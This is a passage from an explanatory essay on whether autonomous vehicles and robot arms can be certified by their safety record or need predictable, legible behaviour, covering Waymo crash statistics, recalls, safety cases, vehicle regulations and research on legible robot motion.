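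### Ordinary failures or unpredictable machines

There is a strong case that both crashes were ordinary failures of engineering and management. Uber knew that people crossed the road there, switched off a working brake system, cut the crew from two to one and rarely checked the remaining operator. Cruise let a car move by itself moments after the car hit something it could not identify. People could have recognised these dangers without a new theory of neural networks, and Uber had fixed many of its technical faults within nine months.

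Another view is that the crashes were caused by unstable learned perception, which made the cars' behaviour impossible to anticipate. Neither system reported a broken sensor or crashed program, so there was no malfunction to detect. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Cruise employees dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash as an "insane hypothetical". Koopman partly supports this view, calling the car's prediction brittle and warning that driverless cars will keep meeting situations their designers consider unforeseeable. But he thinks both the software and the company's procedures can be fixed, and that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early.

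Designers did not need to predict the exact sequence of labels or the exact error in position, and the second view is right that nobody could have. They knew that perception would sometimes be wrong, and could have asked how the rest of the car would respond. Uber's engineers could have tested this in simulation by changing a pedestrian's label every half-second as she crossed the road. The car would have failed to anticipate her path, and the engineers would have found the fault without knowing why a real classifier changes its labels.

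## Approving driverless cars by their record

Investigators can learn from a single crash what went wrong, but not how often such crashes happen. Companies that run driverless cars now publish crash statistics. Their supporters argue that regulators should accept a car that crashes far less often than human drivers over enough miles, even though nobody can follow how its networks reach their outputs.

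### The case for judging by results

People want certification because they want fewer injuries, and interpretability is only one way to achieve that. A car that hits more pedestrians is more dangerous, even if an engineer can follow its every decision. Doctors and regulators have long judged treatments by their results. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, and regulators still approve medicines mainly on trial results.

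A driving record can also reveal hazards that nobody wrote down. Uber's engineers never required their software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so a test based on their requirements would have missed the problem. Driving on real streets exposes the software to such people. It also tests the whole service at once, including the maps, the sensors and the remote staff.

Delaying approval can also lead to injuries. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, calculates that its cars have been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. If regulators had kept the cars off the road until someone could interpret their neural networks, most of those additional crashes would presumably have happened.

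### What Waymo's miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes four main comparisons, which include every qualifying crash regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
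| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

Waymo calculates 95 per cent confidence intervals by treating crashes as independent random events. The published rates imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average from about 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is exact, the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 per cent. For injuries of any kind, the larger count of about 182 gives a narrower range of 79 to 85 per cent.

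Those ranges allow for chance but not for mistakes in the data. Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Three more serious cases would lower the reduction from 95 per cent to 90 per cent, which is still very large.

The result has also barely changed as the mileage studied has grown nearly fortyfold. The earlier paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles*, found an 80 per cent reduction in injury crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of the kinds of crashes that driverless cars have.

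The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's total. The smaller improvement may be because drivers behind find the cars' braking hard to anticipate, or because any car has trouble avoiding a vehicle that is about to hit it from behind. The totals do not distinguish between these explanations.

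### Who the cars are compared with

The benchmark comes from police reports and estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the benchmark population, while a Waymo crash normally involves only one from Waymo's fleet.

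Definitions of a crash differ too. Waymo must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury, and Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports 797 such crashes in six months. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. People often do not report such minor collisions to the police, so Waymo mainly compares crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. When it compares crashes causing any injury, it also assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

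San Francisco accounts for 30 per cent of the miles but about 54 per cent of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, because the human crash rate there is high. If the true San Francisco benchmark were half the published one, the overall reduction would still be about 76 per cent.

Critics quoted by Infobae object that the benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found some evidence against the point about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that in this comparison Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models with modern driver assistance.

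The point about distracted drivers is harder to answer. A sober, attentive driver would be a tougher benchmark, but nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Waymo has made that comparison in simulation. For crash rates, it defends using the whole driving population as the benchmark because it wants to know how its cars change the roads as they are now. That comparison is useful to a city, but a careful driver can't use it to judge whether taking a Waymo would be safer than driving themselves.

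Empty cars also make the record look slightly better, since they have nobody aboard to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their recent miles in California without a passenger. But airbags deploy in empty cars too, and crashes with airbag deployment fell by a similar amount, so empty cars cannot explain much of the difference.

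The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US motor insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the institute also found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, nearly the same as Waymo's own figure. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate, but this was probably based on very few miles because its public service there opened only in 2025.

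The IIHS study is the best outside support for Waymo's claim, although it is not fully independent. No national rule requires companies to publish their mileage, so the institute had to use Waymo's own figures. The institute's president, David Harkey, told reporters that the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

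Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough. The rule of three, used earlier for flight hours, shows why. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), 1.10 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2025. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car does better, its developers need:

```
3 / (1.10 per 100 million miles) ≈ 273 million miles without a death
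```

Waymo's total is almost exactly that distance, but Waymo does not pass the test because at least two people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. Tucson.com's *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was killed by another car, whose driver fled. Waymo's method ignores fault, so both deaths have to count, even though few people would blame the Waymo in either crash. With two deaths, the required distance rises to about 572 million miles. Waymo added 50 million miles between March and June, and at that rate it would need about eighteen more months with no further deaths.

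Even then the comparison would be poor, because the national rate includes fast rural roads and Waymo's miles are mostly on city streets. The distance required without a death also rises as the national rate falls. That rate fell to 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles in the first quarter of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026). At that rate, the required distance is 303 million miles.

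Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using a slightly lower death rate, they got 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph about 12.5 years. They also calculated that measuring the cars' death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. The uncertainty in a count of k deaths is about 1.96/√k, so the cars would have to drive far enough for 96 deaths to occur. That would take the same fleet 400 years, and it would take Waymo a little over 40 years at its present pace.

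Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe through test driving alone before selling them, and would need other methods. They were right about deaths, but Waymo's injury record became convincing within a few years, because injuries are far more common than deaths and its cars' injury rate is much lower than that of human drivers. It would have taken much longer to show that a car was only 10 per cent safer than human drivers.

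However, Waymo's strongest evidence that it can safely carry passengers without a driver comes from having done so, and regulators had to let it start without that evidence.

### When the record stops describing the car

A medicine stays the same after it is approved, but a driverless car's software changes often. Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions because dividing them would leave too few for firm conclusions. The combined record is a reasonable measure of how the service has performed so far, but it is weaker evidence about the newest version. If a new version drove 50 million miles without a death, that would show only that its death rate is below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the national rate.

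A bad update takes longer to detect when the crashes it makes more common are rare. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, Waymo would see about five a week instead of between two and three, and could be fairly sure of the change within a couple of months. One that doubled the rate of serious crashes would cause one every 45 million miles instead of every 90 million, and the change could go undetected for more than a year.

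New cities raise the same problem. If the cars do well in all five cities, and the next one is similar, we can be 95 per cent confident only that they would do badly in fewer than about 45 per cent of such cities. Millions of miles in Phoenix do not improve that figure. Waymo tests in each city before carrying passengers there, but none of the five has much snow, so the record provides no evidence of how the cars would drive in a Detroit winter.

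Cars in a fleet can also share the same fault. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo slowed for a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road and then drove into the water. The resulting recall covered 3,791 cars, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

Cars that share a fault can fail together, so their crashes can't be assumed to be independent. Suppose 300 cars are working in a city during a flash flood and one in ten meets a flooded road. The fleet then has 30 dangerous events in an afternoon, even if its record had looked excellent for years. The useful sample size for this hazard is the number of floods.

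Sharing software also has an advantage, because one update can repair the whole fleet. On the day of the flood, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive in bad weather and changed their maps. Narrowing the operational design domain this way is much quicker than finding and fixing the cause, and it did not require anyone to understand why the software had misjudged the water.

Repairing a fault in the software has been harder. In late 2025 the Austin school district listed 19 times Waymos had illegally passed stopped school buses, once while a student was still in the road. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the district counted at least five violations after Waymo's corrective update. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA began investigating in November 2026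 whether the remedy had failed, and that most of the known violations followed it.

Closed freeway lanes caused similar trouble. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports that Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June after at least 13 had driven into closed work zones, six of them in Phoenix. The company had already stopped using freeways while it worked on the problem. Its cars were back on freeways by October, and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts 11 more closed-lane incidents by 9 November. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide and filed another recall.

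None of the November incidents caused a collision, so a table of crashes would not contain them. The Tucson.com report even notes that NHTSA's crash data showed no Phoenix incidents connected with freeway construction, although the recall lists six entries into work zones there. Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways anyway. A regulator who looked only at the crash comparisons would have had no warning of either problem. (Human drivers also pass school buses and stray into work zones, and there is no good count of how often, so these cases do not show that Waymo is worse.)

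A second recall that month followed a crash at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo stopped when an officer told it to, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, and drove forward into another vehicle. The failure resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

### What a safety case adds

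Waymo, too, relies on more than its record. It says that it decides whether to release each new configuration by testing it against set criteria, and that its crash comparisons are not meant to establish what level of safety is acceptable. A safety case explains why those tests and criteria are enough, and the record after release serves as a check on that reasoning.

The best-known standard for such a case is UL 4600, which the US standards organisation UL published in 2020 and which Koopman, the safety researcher who analysed the Cruise crash, did much to write. UL 4600 sets no number of miles and no pass mark. It gives developers long lists of matters to address, from gaps in training data to cleaning the sensors, and expects them to explain any they leave out. It also calls for an independent assessment. For school buses, part of the case might look like this:

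- Claim: the car stops for a school bus whose red lights are flashing.
- Argument: the software recognises such buses throughout the operational design domain, and the planner always stops for one it has recognised.
- Evidence: results from labelled images, simulations and a closed track, with buses in rain, in low sun and half hidden by other traffic.
- Indicator in service: the share of stopped buses that the cars pass illegally.

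UL 4600 calls such measures safety performance indicators and ties each one to a particular claim. If a car passes a school bus without hurting anyone, the crash statistics don't change, but the incident shows that the claim, as written, is false. Engineers must then find out whether the evidence or the argument was wrong.

This also reduces the problem of software updates. A new version has no road miles yet, but developers can repeat the simulations and track tests and check which claims the change affects. The road miles of earlier versions then support the narrower claim that the developer's tests have predicted its cars' behaviour well. Each release that performs as predicted gives more reason to trust the prediction for the next one.

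Safety cases also have weaknesses. The people who write one want it to succeed, and assessors have no formula for deciding when the evidence is enough. Cruise had a safety organisation, but its rule for what to do after a collision was wrong. Outsiders usually cannot check the reasoning because companies treat the full case as confidential. Waymo lets anyone download its crash data but has not published the complete case behind its releases.

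An assessor still has to understand why passing the tests is good evidence that the car will stop for buses on the street, but doesn't have to understand how the network's weights produce that behaviour.

### One network from camera to steering

A car's design determines how much of a safety argument an assessor can check. In the traditional design, one stage turns sensor data into a list of objects, another predicts where the objects will go, and a planner chooses a path. Each stage may contain neural networks, but people can read the outputs passed from one stage to the next. This allowed investigators in Tempe to list the labels Uber's software had given the pedestrian.

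An end-to-end system uses a single network to turn sensor data directly into steering and speed, or into a path for the car to follow. The network learns mostly from recordings of people driving. Tesla described version 12 of its driving software, released widely in 2024, as one such network that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code.

With this design, a single network can learn to use information that a list of objects leaves out, such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder. Programmers also don't have to write a rule for every situation, which avoids bad rules like Uber's. But the design removes several places where engineers could look for mistakes.

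A driverless car may be required to leave a metre of space when passing a cyclist. In a staged system, engineers can test separately whether the first stage locates cyclists accurately, and might prove that the planner keeps the required distance from every cyclist the first stage reports. In an end-to-end system, they can only test the whole network with many cyclists and measure the gap each time. If the car passes one too closely, they cannot easily tell whether the network failed to detect the cyclist, misjudged the distance or learned from people who drive too close. Retraining the network to fix this may also change how the car behaves at traffic lights.

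Developers have offered several answers:

- Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in 2025 that its network can also be asked for readable outputs, such as a map of occupied space or a description in words, which engineers use for checking. The company also replays difficult situations in a learned simulator.
- Wayve, a London company that has long promoted end-to-end driving, built LINGO-2, a model that comments on its driving in ordinary language. It also uses models that generate artificial video to test situations too rare or dangerous to film.
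- Nvidia pairs an end-to-end system with a separate, conventionally designed one that can take over, an arrangement similar to the runtime monitors in aircraft.
- Waymo said in December 2025 that it trains its stages together as one system but keeps a readable description of objects and roads between them, and checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

The readable outputs help engineers, but they are weaker evidence of what the car acted on than the list of objects in a staged system, where the planner receives only that list. In an end-to-end network, the map on the screen and the steering command may come from different branches, so the screen could show a cyclist correctly while the steering branch does not respond to the cyclist. Commentary in words has the same weakness. Nvidia's and Waymo's checking systems seem stronger for safety because they can stop a bad command whatever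 its cause, provided they have detected the cyclist.

Nobody could tell from a crash record alone which design a car used, and supporters of end-to-end driving can fairly say that this is how it should be. But the design matters when engineers fix a fault, because they then have to judge whether the old record still applies to the new version. They can often say which situations a corrected rule affects, but they have a much weaker basis for applying the old record after retraining one large network.

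### What regulators ask

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA sets standards for features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but it does not approve a car before sale, and no federal standard tests how well an automated system drives. The agency requires companies to report crashes, and can investigate and seek a recall if it finds a defect. Of the arrangements discussed here, this comes closest to approval by record, although the agency judges the cars after they are on the road. It does not require an automated car's behaviour to be predictable or explainable.

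States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California requires permits, a recording of at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and a plan that tells police and firefighters how to deal with the car. The plan helps emergency crews predict how the car will behave, at least once it has stopped.

In Europe an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles, 2022/1426, requires the manufacturer to explain its safety concept to auditors and to pass tests. It also requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards other road users, so that the car moves steadily and reduces risk before a situation becomes critical. Strictly, this requires the car to predict people rather than be predictable to them, though steady driving helps with both. The transparency rules for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act do not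 apply directly to cars, but lawmakers must take them into account when they write future vehicle rules.

The United Nations writes vehicle regulations that many countries, including those of the EU, use for type approval. Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, covers driver assistance systems, where a person remains responsible. It has more requirements for making the system understandable than the other regulations do, because the driver has to supervise. The system must show its status, notify the driver of manoeuvres it is about to start, and check that the driver is paying attention. Manufacturers must not describe the system in ways that make people overestimate what it can do.

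The UN adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They consist of a regulation, apparently numbered 185, for countries that use type approval, and a Global Technical Regulation that countries with different systems, such as the United States, can adopt into their own law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, notes that the draft took about ten years to write and relies on a safety case instead of a single measure of performance. In a session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts put more weight on the manufacturer's safety management and on monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

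According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global version requires a safety management system, testing in simulation and on tracks and real roads, a comprehensive safety case, and reporting after the cars enter service. *ADS* does not list interpretability among the requirements.

| Rules | Who decides before sale or use | On predictable behaviour | On explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | The manufacturer | Nothing specific | Crash reports |
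| California | State agencies | A plan for emergency crews | A recording of the seconds before a collision |
| EU, fully automated vehicles | An approval authority | Anticipate others and drive steadily | The safety concept, explained to auditors |
| UN No. 171, driver assistance | An approval authority | Tell the driver about status and coming manoeuvres | Honest information about what the system can do |
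| UN, automated driving | An approval authority, or as national law decides | Requirements for interaction with users | A safety case and recorded driving data |

An end-to-end car could qualify under any of these rules if its manufacturer had good enough evidence. The UN approach makes this harder than the American one because the manufacturer has to persuade somebody before the cars are on the road. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the new rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework". The United States could adopt the global version and still let manufacturers certify their own cars. NHTSA might then ask to see a safety case only after something had gone wrong.

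## Robots whose movements people can read

A worker who shares a table with a robot arm may have half a second to judge which way the arm is about to move, while an authority can spend months on a safety case. The worker has little to go on except the arm's movement. *Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Grushko, Vysocký and colleagues, 2021) explains that when a robot's task varies a lot, workers find its movements hard to predict and may feel anxious when it changes course and comes towards them.

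People can predict a robot arm's movements without reading its software, as they can with a lift, and readable software may not help them. One common planning method, which involves no machine learning, tries random arm positions until it finds a sequence that reaches the goal without a collision. Even if engineers have inspected every line of such a planner, the arm may still twist unexpectedly on its way to a cup.

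### Two inferences in opposite directions

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that predictability and legibility are separate properties and can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer expects once they know the goal, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Roboticists used to assume that predictable motion would also make a robot's intentions obvious. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) illustrates the difference with handwriting. Friends expect a person's diary to be in that person's usual scrawl, which makes the scrawl predictable but no easier to read.

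The mathematics starts with a cost, C, which is low for paths that the observer would consider efficient. It might be the length of the path, for example. People tend to expect others to pursue goals efficiently, and psychologists have found that infants apply the same expectation to robots. The most predictable path is therefore the one with the lowest cost:

```
predictability(path) = exp(−C(path))
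```

For legibility, the model treats the observer as a Bayesian who updates a probability for each possible goal as the robot moves:

```
P(goal | path so far)  ∝  P(goal) × exp(−C(path so far) − V(here, goal)) / exp(−V(start, goal))
```

V is the minimum cost of a route from a point to a goal. The fraction compares reaching the goal via the path taken so far with going there directly, so a goal becomes more probable if the robot has moved towards it efficiently. P(goal) is the probability the observer assigned to the goal before the robot moved.

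The legibility of a whole path is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal along the way:

```
legibility(path) = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) × f(t) dt  /  ∫ f(t) dt
```

The weight f(t) is usually the time remaining, so early moments count most. By the end, any path reveals its goal.

### Two cups on a table

Suppose two cups stand on a table, both 60 cm in front of a robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left of centre and the other 10 cm to the right. The robot's goal is the right-hand cup. Each extra 5 cm of travel divides a path's probability by e, or about 2.7.

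The cost of the path so far is the same whichever cup the robot wants, so it cancels. The cups were also equally far away at the start, and the observer had no reason to favour either. Only the remaining distances matter:

```
P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(distance to left cup − distance to right cup) / 5))
```

Halfway along a straight path, the hand is 30.4 cm from the right-hand cup and 33.5 cm from the other. The observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.63)), or 65 per cent. The table compares this path with one that swings out to the right first.

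| Distance forward | Straight path: distance to the right | Probability of right cup | Exaggerated path: distance to the right | Probability of right cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 cm | 50% | 0 cm | 50% |
| 15 cm | 2.5 cm | 55% | 10 cm | 70% |
| 30 cm | 5 cm | 65% | 15 cm | 85% |
| 45 cm | 7.5 cm | 83% | 15 cm | 94% |
| 60 cm | 10 cm | 98% | 10 cm | 98% |

An observer who acts once they are 80 per cent sure could start before the halfway point on the exaggerated path, but would have to wait until nearly three quarters of the way along the straight one. If the rows are equally spaced in time, with weights of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the legibility scores are 0.67 for the exaggerated path and 0.58 for the straight one. The exaggerated path is about 65 cm long instead of 61, so its predictability score is just under half that of the straight path.

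Dragan and Srinivasa's planner starts with the most predictable path and adjusts it repeatedly to raise the legibility score. These adjustments produce the exaggerated outward swing, so nobody has to program it.

### What people saw on video

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test whether observers behave like the model. The participants watched videos in which a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reached for one of two nearby objects along either a predictable or a legible path. Some participants drew the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it on a scale from 1 to 7. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

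The predictable paths scored an average of 0.8 points higher for matching expectations. The legible paths scored 6.75 for fast, correct guesses, compared with 5.73 for the predictable ones and about 2.5 for random guessing. Both differences were statistically significant but small, and the type of path explained only about 2 per cent of the variation between answers.

HERB did not fit the theory, because people found its legible path at least as expected as its straight one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to go round the other object, while another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. The formulas depend on what the observer considers efficient, which may differ from person to person when the machine is unfamiliar. People can learn how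 a robot moves, but early results suggested that practice helped much less when the motion was unnatural.

### Making tea with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested whether legible motion helps people get work done, which videos do not show. Eighteen people filled tea orders alongside the robot HERB. HERB reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with predictable motion, legible motion, and "functional" motion from a planner that tries random positions.

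The main test was an order where the two possible cups stood close together. The researchers measured coordination time, from the start of the robot's movement until the person named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. Legible motion cut it by 33 per cent compared with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. Functional motion was much the slowest. (The researchers had deliberately chosen the least legible of several functional paths, so the result exaggerates how badly such planners usually do.)

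Most of that gain was lost by the time the order was finished. Fifteen people finished sooner with legible motion, but the average difference in total time was not statistically significant. Some participants identified the cup early, then hesitated and looked back at the robot to make sure. A worker with more practice might stop checking, though nobody tested that. When the cups stood further apart, legible motion had no advantage because the straight path was already clear enough.

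Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion overall. They felt no safer with it than with predictable motion, and most were surprisingly comfortable even with the erratic functional motion. Dragan and colleagues suspected that the laboratory setting made people trust the robot too much. If so, a person's comfort is a poor measure of whether they can anticipate a machine.

The participants also rated the legible motion as slightly more predictable, and some wrongly called the straight motion inefficient. They seem to have decided that they would have expected whichever movement was easiest to work with. When 16 other people watched the movements on video without having to guess a goal, they chose the straight path as the expected one about 70 per cent of the time. A company that simply asked its workers whether a robot was predictable could therefore get a misleading answer.

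One participant noticed that the order of the cups repeated, and coordinated almost instantly with the functional arm. He already knew the goal, so the robot's motion did not have to reveal it. A light on the correct cup might show everyone the goal. Grushko and colleagues similarly used devices that communicate the robot's planned path to the worker through touch.

### Too much exaggeration

The outward swing helps only up to a point. In the cup example, suppose the hand has moved 30 cm forward and a metre to the right. The formula gives the right-hand cup 98 per cent, the same as when the hand is touching it, but a real person would more likely conclude that the robot had broken.

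Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, with a commonly used cost function, their planner could exaggerate a movement without limit. They therefore put a ceiling on the path's cost and tested different ceilings with 297 people. Legibility rose as the ceiling went up to 40 and then stopped improving, even at 320. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the path with a ceiling of 40 were more confident of the robot's goal than those who saw the most extreme path. The people who saw the most extreme path were also more likely to think the robot was going for neither object.

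A safe path may also differ from a legible one. If there is an obstacle on the right, a person expects the robot to keep well clear of it, but a planner that maximises legibility may move the arm closer to the obstacle to show that the robot is reaching for the right-hand cup. Engineers need to set a separate minimum distance between the arm and the obstacle, and the planner has to find the most legible movement that keeps that distance.

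The longer path also takes more time if the arm moves at the same speed. In the cup example, the exaggerated path would take about 6 per cent longer than the straight one. The tea experiment could not measure this delay because the researchers gave every movement the same duration, so the arm must have moved faster on its longer paths. The extra time would be worthwhile if it saved a colleague a second of waiting, but it would be wasted on a night shift with nobody watching.

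In some scenes, a robot can do little to make its target clearer by changing its path. If three cups stand in a row 20 cm apart and the robot reaches straight ahead for the middle one, the observer assigns that cup a probability of only 47 per cent at the halfway point. Swinging 5 cm to the right lowers this to 42 per cent and makes the right-hand cup slightly more probable than the middle one. The straight path is the most legible, and a robot that needs to be clearer has to use a light, a screen or speech.

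### When several people are watching

The legibility score gives most weight to early movement, which helps only people who see it. Suppose a second person looks up when the hand is three quarters of the way along the exaggerated path. The hand is now moving left, back towards the right-hand cup but also towards the other one. If this person judges only by what they see as the hand covers half of the remaining distance, the formula gives a 62 per cent probability that the right-hand cup is the target. On the straight path it would be 72 per cent, so the exaggerated path is less clear to this person, even though it is clearer to the first observer.

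How easily people can read a movement also depends on where they sit. For someone at the side of the table, one cup is behind the other, so a swing to the right looks like a change in depth. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes planning motion for several observers, including motion that is deliberately hard to read. According to the paper, the best plan depends on what information each observer has and how they reason from it. A robot in a packed warehouse would have to guess both for everyone in sight.

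Moving robots pose a further complication because the people around them are also moving. Earlier researchers adapted the method to corridors, where the robot has to show whether it will pass on the left or the right. Geldenbott and Leung also planned for how the robot's movement would change what the other person believed, and therefore where that person walked. Without this, the robot and the person could both move to the same side, even if both signalled clearly.

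### What changes when the movement is learned

Engineers can make a conventional planner's motion more legible by changing the quantity that the planner maximises. A robot's policy, the rule that turns what it senses into movement, may instead be a neural network trained on recordings of people operating the robot. The network contains no such written quantity, so engineers have to get legible motion from the training examples, from a reward during training, or from another program that adjusts the network's output.

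Vision-language-action models make this more pressing because developers want to use them in robots that do many household and factory tasks. These networks turn camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the blue cup", into movements. Developers build them from models already trained on images and text. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) explains that many of these systems use language mainly to specify the goal, and that developers assume a network that accurately reproduces recorded movements will also preserve the link between a movement and the words describing it.

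Accuracy of this kind is a poor measure of legibility. Suppose the recording follows the straight path to the right-hand cup, and two networks each miss its halfway point by 5 cm, one to the left and the other to the right. Training would penalise both errors equally, but the observer assigns the right-hand cup a probability of 50 per cent after the first network's movement and 77 per cent after the second's.

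A person who instructs a robot already knows the goal and mainly needs predictable motion, while a colleague who did not hear the instruction needs legible motion. The instructor also needs legible motion if the robot may have misunderstood, because seeing early that it is reaching for the wrong cup leaves time to stop it.

Learned policies can also make motion hard to predict in ways that a smooth planned path does not. Even with a frozen network, a robot arm may reach for the same cup a little differently each time, because a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that people may recognise a robot's goal and still be surprised by jitter, an abrupt change of plan or a strange recovery from a mistake. It recommends that a robot's motion and fallback behaviour become more predictable as the robot becomes less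 certain. If movement cannot make its goal clear, the robot should give way or ask.

### Training robots to be readable

Researchers have begun to train for these properties directly. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a path in small steps. Engineers can choose how legible the path should be, from ambiguous to distinct. This fits the evidence from the tea experiment better than constant exaggeration does, since the robot could use wide movements only for cups that stand close together.

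In shared control, a person steers a robot arm, for example with a joystick, while the robot predicts what they want and helps. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) makes this prediction legible, since the robot has no goal of its own to reveal. The arm's movement shows which object the robot predicts the person wants, and how much control the robot takes shows its confidence in that prediction. A person who sees the arm drift towards the wrong object can correct it before it gets there.

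Robots can also learn from people's corrections, and legible motion might improve those corrections. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that earlier studies linked legible motion to greater comfort, trust and perceived safety, but that its effects on the quality of corrections remained largely unexplored. In the tea experiment, however, perceived safety did not improve.

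Some of this work has a weakness in how it measures success. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) scores its robot's movements with the 2013 legibility formula, using path length as the cost, as in the cup example. The formula is easy to apply and gives the same answer every time. However, a high score shows only that the movement would be clear to the observer the formula assumes, and HERB showed that real observers can expect something quite different.

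*SLOT-V* (2022) addresses that problem by learning the model of the observer from data instead of having engineers write it. An earlier project, *Adaptation and Transfer of Robot Motion Policies for Close Proximity Human-Robot Interaction*, put people in virtual reality with a simulated robot arm and trained the arm to move predictably around them. The researchers then repeated the work with a real arm opposite a person, because it is hard to judge how safe people feel around a robot that cannot hit them.

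Such tests with people matter most for vision-language-action models, which will control robots in more varied settings than a tea table. Developers usually judge these models by how often they complete a task, and tests of whether bystanders can read the robots' movements appear to be rare.

### Robot safety standards

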